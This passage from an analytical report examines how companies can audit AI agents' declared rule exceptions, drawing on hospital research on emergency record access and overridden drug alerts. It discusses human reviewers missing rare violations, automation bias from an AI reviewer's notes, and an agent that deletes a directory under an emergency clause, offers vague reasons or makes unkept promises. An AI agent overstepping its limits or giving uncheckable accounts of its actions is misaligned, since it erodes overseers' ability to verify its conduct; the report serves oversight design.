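Planting violations in the queue makes them more common again. Adding 80 to the mixed queue of 246 entries would raise the share of violations to 50% and reduce the modelled miss rate from 25% to 16%. People would need almost seven hours to read the planted entries, at five minutes each. None of the experiments above tested whether planting entries keeps people alert, so the estimated reduction in misses depends entirely on the model.

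Planted entries give more certain measurements. If people caught 20 of 100 planted entries, the company could conclude that the true catch rate is between about 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to show that h is far below 100%. The company should vary the entries' difficulty, because Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, and people presumably catch fewer violations that look like honest exceptions.

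The system should reveal each planted entry as soon as the person has judged it. This would give people feedback on the ones they miss, which real violations are too rare to provide. It would also prevent confusion about the ones they catch, since a person who suspects that an alarming entry is another test may respond slowly to a real violation.

### Rotation and warning signals

Giving each person short turns could limit the decline in the testers' catch rate, but if people stop 17% of violations when they start and 5% after 50 prompts, even perfect rotation would only keep them at 17%. Rotation may be more valuable for people who begin by checking carefully and then tire. A company could check for this pattern by comparing how many planted entries each person catches early and late in a shift. If people miss violations because violations are too rare, a break won't help much, because the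 next batch will contain just as few.

Another remedy is to show people where to be careful. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

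The trial tested the two signals together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light may have produced most of the benefit by showing the physicians which recommendations were wrong. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, which may have made the errors easier for other models to spot. If three models shared the reviewer's misreading of the emergency clause, the light for "exports-old" would be green, and people might check the entry less carefully than they would with no light.

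### Testing a remedy on the company's own people

A company can compare remedies by testing people on old entries with known answers, but it also has to measure how often they make the same mistakes without the AI reviewer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That count includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone. For example, if 30% of people wrongly approve an entry without help and 45% do so after reading a wrong note from the reviewer, the note accounts for only 15 of the 45 percentage points.

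The company should therefore randomly assign its people to judge the entries either with or without the reviewer's note. Some of the notes would be wrong. The company can test each remedy on an additional group. It should also count how often people reject justified exceptions, so that it doesn't mistake stricter people for more discerning ones.

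## Hospital records: emergency access and overridden alerts

Hospitals have collected declared exceptions from their staff for more than 20 years. Some are for opening patient files without the usual permission, and others are for prescribing a drug despite a computer warning. In both cases the person gives a reason on the spot, and someone else may check it later. These declarations show what happens to stated reasons once exceptions are routine, and how far other data can confirm them. They can't show how a language model would err as a reviewer, because people write them.

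### Breaking the glass

A hospital can't predict who will need which patient's file. If a patient collapses on a ward where nobody belongs to their care team, a strict access rule could lead to the patient's death. Many systems therefore have an override for staff and log each use of it. This is usually called "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm.

The override easily becomes routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on exceptions. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

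*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, describes a hospital in Buenos Aires that introduced rules for the most common legitimate cases, such as a family doctor who had seen the patient in the last 180 days. Anyone whose access fell outside the rules had to give a reason in a pop-up window. Over a year, 15% of 20.5 million accesses needed a reason, or about 8,400 a day from a workforce of 7,500.

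Nobody can read that many. Alassia and colleagues call auditing cumbersome and costly, and don't report how many of the reasons anyone checked. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011), US hospitals commonly looked for misuse only after a complaint or when the patient was famous. Many hospitals also use fixed rules that flag, for example, staff who open a relative's or co-worker's file. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that researchers had hardly tested whether such rules find misconduct. Some regulators ask for more. In its checklist *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) tells all care providers to check their logs systematically.

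Hospitals can manage with patchy audits partly because staff fear being caught. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports a non-randomised trial at one medical centre, in which an email sent after an employee's first unauthorised access was 95% effective in preventing another. Employees whom nobody challenged kept opening files without authorisation. An agent has no job to lose, and a warning after one session has no effect on the next unless the company adds it to the agent's instructions or memory. A company that audits 3% of its exception log therefore can't count on those audits to improve the agent's behaviour in the other 97%. The company does have one advantage over a hospital, because a corrected instruction reaches every copy of the agent at once.

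### What people write when they must give a reason

The pop-up window in Buenos Aires offered a few standard reasons and a free-text field. Staff filled in that field about 1.06 million times during the year, and 52% of the entries were either nonsense or acronyms the researchers couldn't interpret.

Staff used the free-text field much less in the second half of the year. Alassia and colleagues suspect that staff had discovered that the standard reason "patient under my care" took only two clicks. New doctors start every June or July, which may also have raised the use of free text in the first half. The system let anyone choose the standard reason without checking it, so the log would have looked tidier in the second half even if staff were opening the same files.

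Prescribing software produces similar text. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years. In 38% of the overrides, they selected no reason. In another 43%, they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. They typed a reason in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless (for example, "CCCC").

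An agent wouldn't type "CCCC" as a reason, because it can easily write a fluent sentence. But that sentence may add no more information than "physician approved override" does. Hospitals can see when their staff have stopped giving real reasons, but a company would find this harder to detect in an agent's exception log. It could track what share of declarations contain a fact that can be checked against a record, and whether that share falls.

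### Explaining accesses from other records

Fabbri and LeFevre tried to explain accesses without relying on stated reasons. They assumed that other records in the hospital's database could explain most legitimate accesses. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on Monday, that would explain why he opened her file. Their program searches for a chain of records that links the patient to the employee and turns it into a sentence that a patient or auditor can read. People can then concentrate on the accesses the program can't explain.

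The researchers tested this on one week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees. Appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same person explained 90% of the accesses. After the program also inferred which employees worked together, it could explain over 94% of those on the last day of the week.

Those percentages overstate how well the method works because an employee's earlier access to the same file counted as an explanation. The log contained about 500,000 different pairs of employee and patient, so roughly 4 million of the 4.5 million accesses were repeats. Appointments, visits and documents explained just 11% of first accesses by an employee to a given patient's file.

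Direct links, such as an appointment with the doctor, explained 13% of first accesses on the last day. This rose to 34% when Fabbri and LeFevre added laboratory, medication and radiology records, and these short explanations remained the most precise. Longer chains that used the inferred work groups raised the figure to 73%, but they were also more likely to explain accesses that had never happened.

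To measure this, the researchers mixed the real accesses with an equal number of invented ones, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With the broader work groups and all the records, only 66% of the accesses that the program explained were real, and the other 34% were invented.

Real misconduct is probably harder to detect than a random pairing. Suppose a nurse in the cancer centre looks up a neighbour her colleague is treating. The program would report that she works with the patient's doctor, and nobody would look further. If she opened the file again a week later, the program would use her first access to explain the second, much as a wrongly cleared exception can become a precedent for the next.

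Other data can show that an exception was plausible without showing that it was justified. Monitoring records might confirm that the ordering system was down when the agent deleted "exports-old", but the outage would make any deletion that night look plausible, including one that freed no useful space.

If 6% of the week's accesses remained unexplained, people would have 270,000 to review, which would take 4,500 hours at one minute each. The unexplained accesses were also a poor guide to misconduct. The departments with the most included anaesthesiology and the nurses who help with intravenous lines across the hospital. Their work was legitimate, but the data rarely recorded which patients they had helped. The equivalent in an exception log would be an agent that does odd jobs for many teams without a ticket for each. A reviewer would keep escalating its entries until the company recorded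 those jobs.

*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012) added patients' diagnoses to the data used to explain accesses, so that a cancer diagnosis could help explain why an oncologist opened a file. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) describes a 2014 system by Menon and colleagues that compared each employee's accesses with those of similar employees and flagged the unusual ones. The system ignored context such as the time of day. Searching for unusual entries seems a weak way to check uses of an emergency clause, because real emergencies are unusual too.

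### How often an override was appropriate

When a doctor prescribes a drug that might interact with another or that the patient is allergic to, the software shows an alert. The doctor can usually override it by giving a reason. Researchers have often checked patients' records to judge whether overrides were appropriate, and their studies are the best evidence on how many declared exceptions are justified.

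*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and between 29% and 100% of the overrides were judged appropriate. Each study used its own criteria, which accounts for some of the variation. Within a study, the people judging the overrides agreed closely (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that people with written criteria and good records can also judge the exceptions in agents' logs consistently.

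The share of overrides that are appropriate varies widely by type of alert. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study by Nanji and colleagues of 157,483 alerts. On average, 53% of overrides were appropriate, but the figure was 92% for allergy alerts and 12% for advice related to kidney function. A company's base rate of appropriate exceptions could vary as much between exception clauses, so a single escalation threshold based on the average would suit neither extreme.

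Rates from one organisation may not hold in another, either. In the two Saudi hospitals, pharmacists judged only 23 of 37 overridden drug-allergy alerts appropriate, and 16 of 37 in a separate category of new drug allergies.

Across all types, they judged 79% of 307 overrides appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, but duplicate-drug alerts made up about four fifths of all overrides. Weighting each type by how often it occurred gives about 87%, though this figure is imprecise because it depends mainly on 37 duplicate-drug cases. By either figure, most overrides were appropriate, even though the stated reasons were nearly worthless. A reviewer would have sent people millions of false alarms if it escalated every entry with an empty reason, and missed the dangerous allergy cases if it cleared them all. The alert type and the patient's record were much better guides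 to whether an override was appropriate than the stated reason.

Two professionals can agree because they share a mistake, and so can two models. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* concludes that most overrides of very severe interaction alerts were justified, because the pharmacists who checked them rarely recommended a change. But the pharmacists also overrode more than 90% of two frequent types of alert, and both professions may have grown used to them. The study has better evidence that overrides were justified for one of these types, which warned about pairs of blood thinners that the patient was never due to take at the same time.

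### Reasons that are promises

"Will monitor as recommended" is one of the most common reasons for overriding an alert. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), it accounted for a third of the overrides examined at another Saudi hospital. Nobody can check a reason like this when the doctor gives it, because it describes something that hasn't happened yet.

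Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked afterwards. They took 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates at practices linked to two Boston hospitals, so the results aren't typical of all doctors. A panel first judged whether each drug combination was acceptable, and passed 338. A pharmacist then read the patients' records to see whether the stated reasons held up:

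| Stated reason | Overrides the panel had passed | Supported by the patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with nothing typed | 80 | 70 (88%) |

Overrides with blank reasons had the best results, but the standard for them was also the easiest to meet. The pharmacist only had to find a possible reason somewhere in the notes, whereas a promise to monitor counted only if the doctor ordered a test within a set time, from three days to 12 weeks depending on the drug. Doctors who didn't order the test may have forgotten rather than lied.

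The panel's finding that 68% of overrides were appropriate is therefore generous. If the panel had also required the stated action to be carried out, only 214 of the 496 overrides, or 43%, would have counted as appropriate.

An agent can make promises too, such as writing in the entry for "exports-old" that it will restore the directory once the disk has been replaced. A reviewer the next morning would find no record that supports or contradicts this, and the agent's session might already have ended, leaving nobody to do it. The company's software could turn each promise into a task with an owner and a deadline, and reopen the entry if the deadline passes. A reviewer that cleared the entry because of the promise alone would be relying on the kind of reason that proved least reliable in Boston.

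### Using stated reasons to correct the rules

Typed reasons are a poor basis for judging single exceptions, but a large collection of them can reveal faults in the rule. In Buenos Aires, the legible half included reasons involving nutrition staff, referrals and billing, which together made up 43% of all typed reasons. The hospital's rules did not cover these cases, and the researchers planned to add them.

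Some alerts are wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one, meant for hospital admissions, that also appeared when an outpatient clinic doctor opened the file. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, cite another that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Doctors kept replying that the patient was already on insulin, and investigators found that the alert failed to detect some earlier doses. In another study they cite, a simple machine-learning classifier with only moderate accuracy (AUROC 0.74) picked out important comments, which helped researchers find malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules.

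Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on summarising the comments that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center write on alerts, which numbered almost 86,000 in a year. For eight of the alerts, GPT-4 and two physicians each summarised the reasons given in a total of 3,919 comments. Five specialists then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's summaries were more complete (3.4 against 2.7) and about equally clear, accurate and useful. The researchers had first removed empty comments, single characters and entries such as "n/a", so the study didn't test GPT-4 on the least informative comments.

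GPT-4's task was to identify why people overrode an alert, which is much easier than judging whether a particular person was right to, so it could take the comments at face value. A company could similarly use a model to group a month of declarations by reason, with a few original entries under each heading so that people can check the grouping. But if many agents had copied the same false claim from a shared note, the summary would list it as a common reason for exceptions, and someone might rewrite the clause to allow those exceptions.
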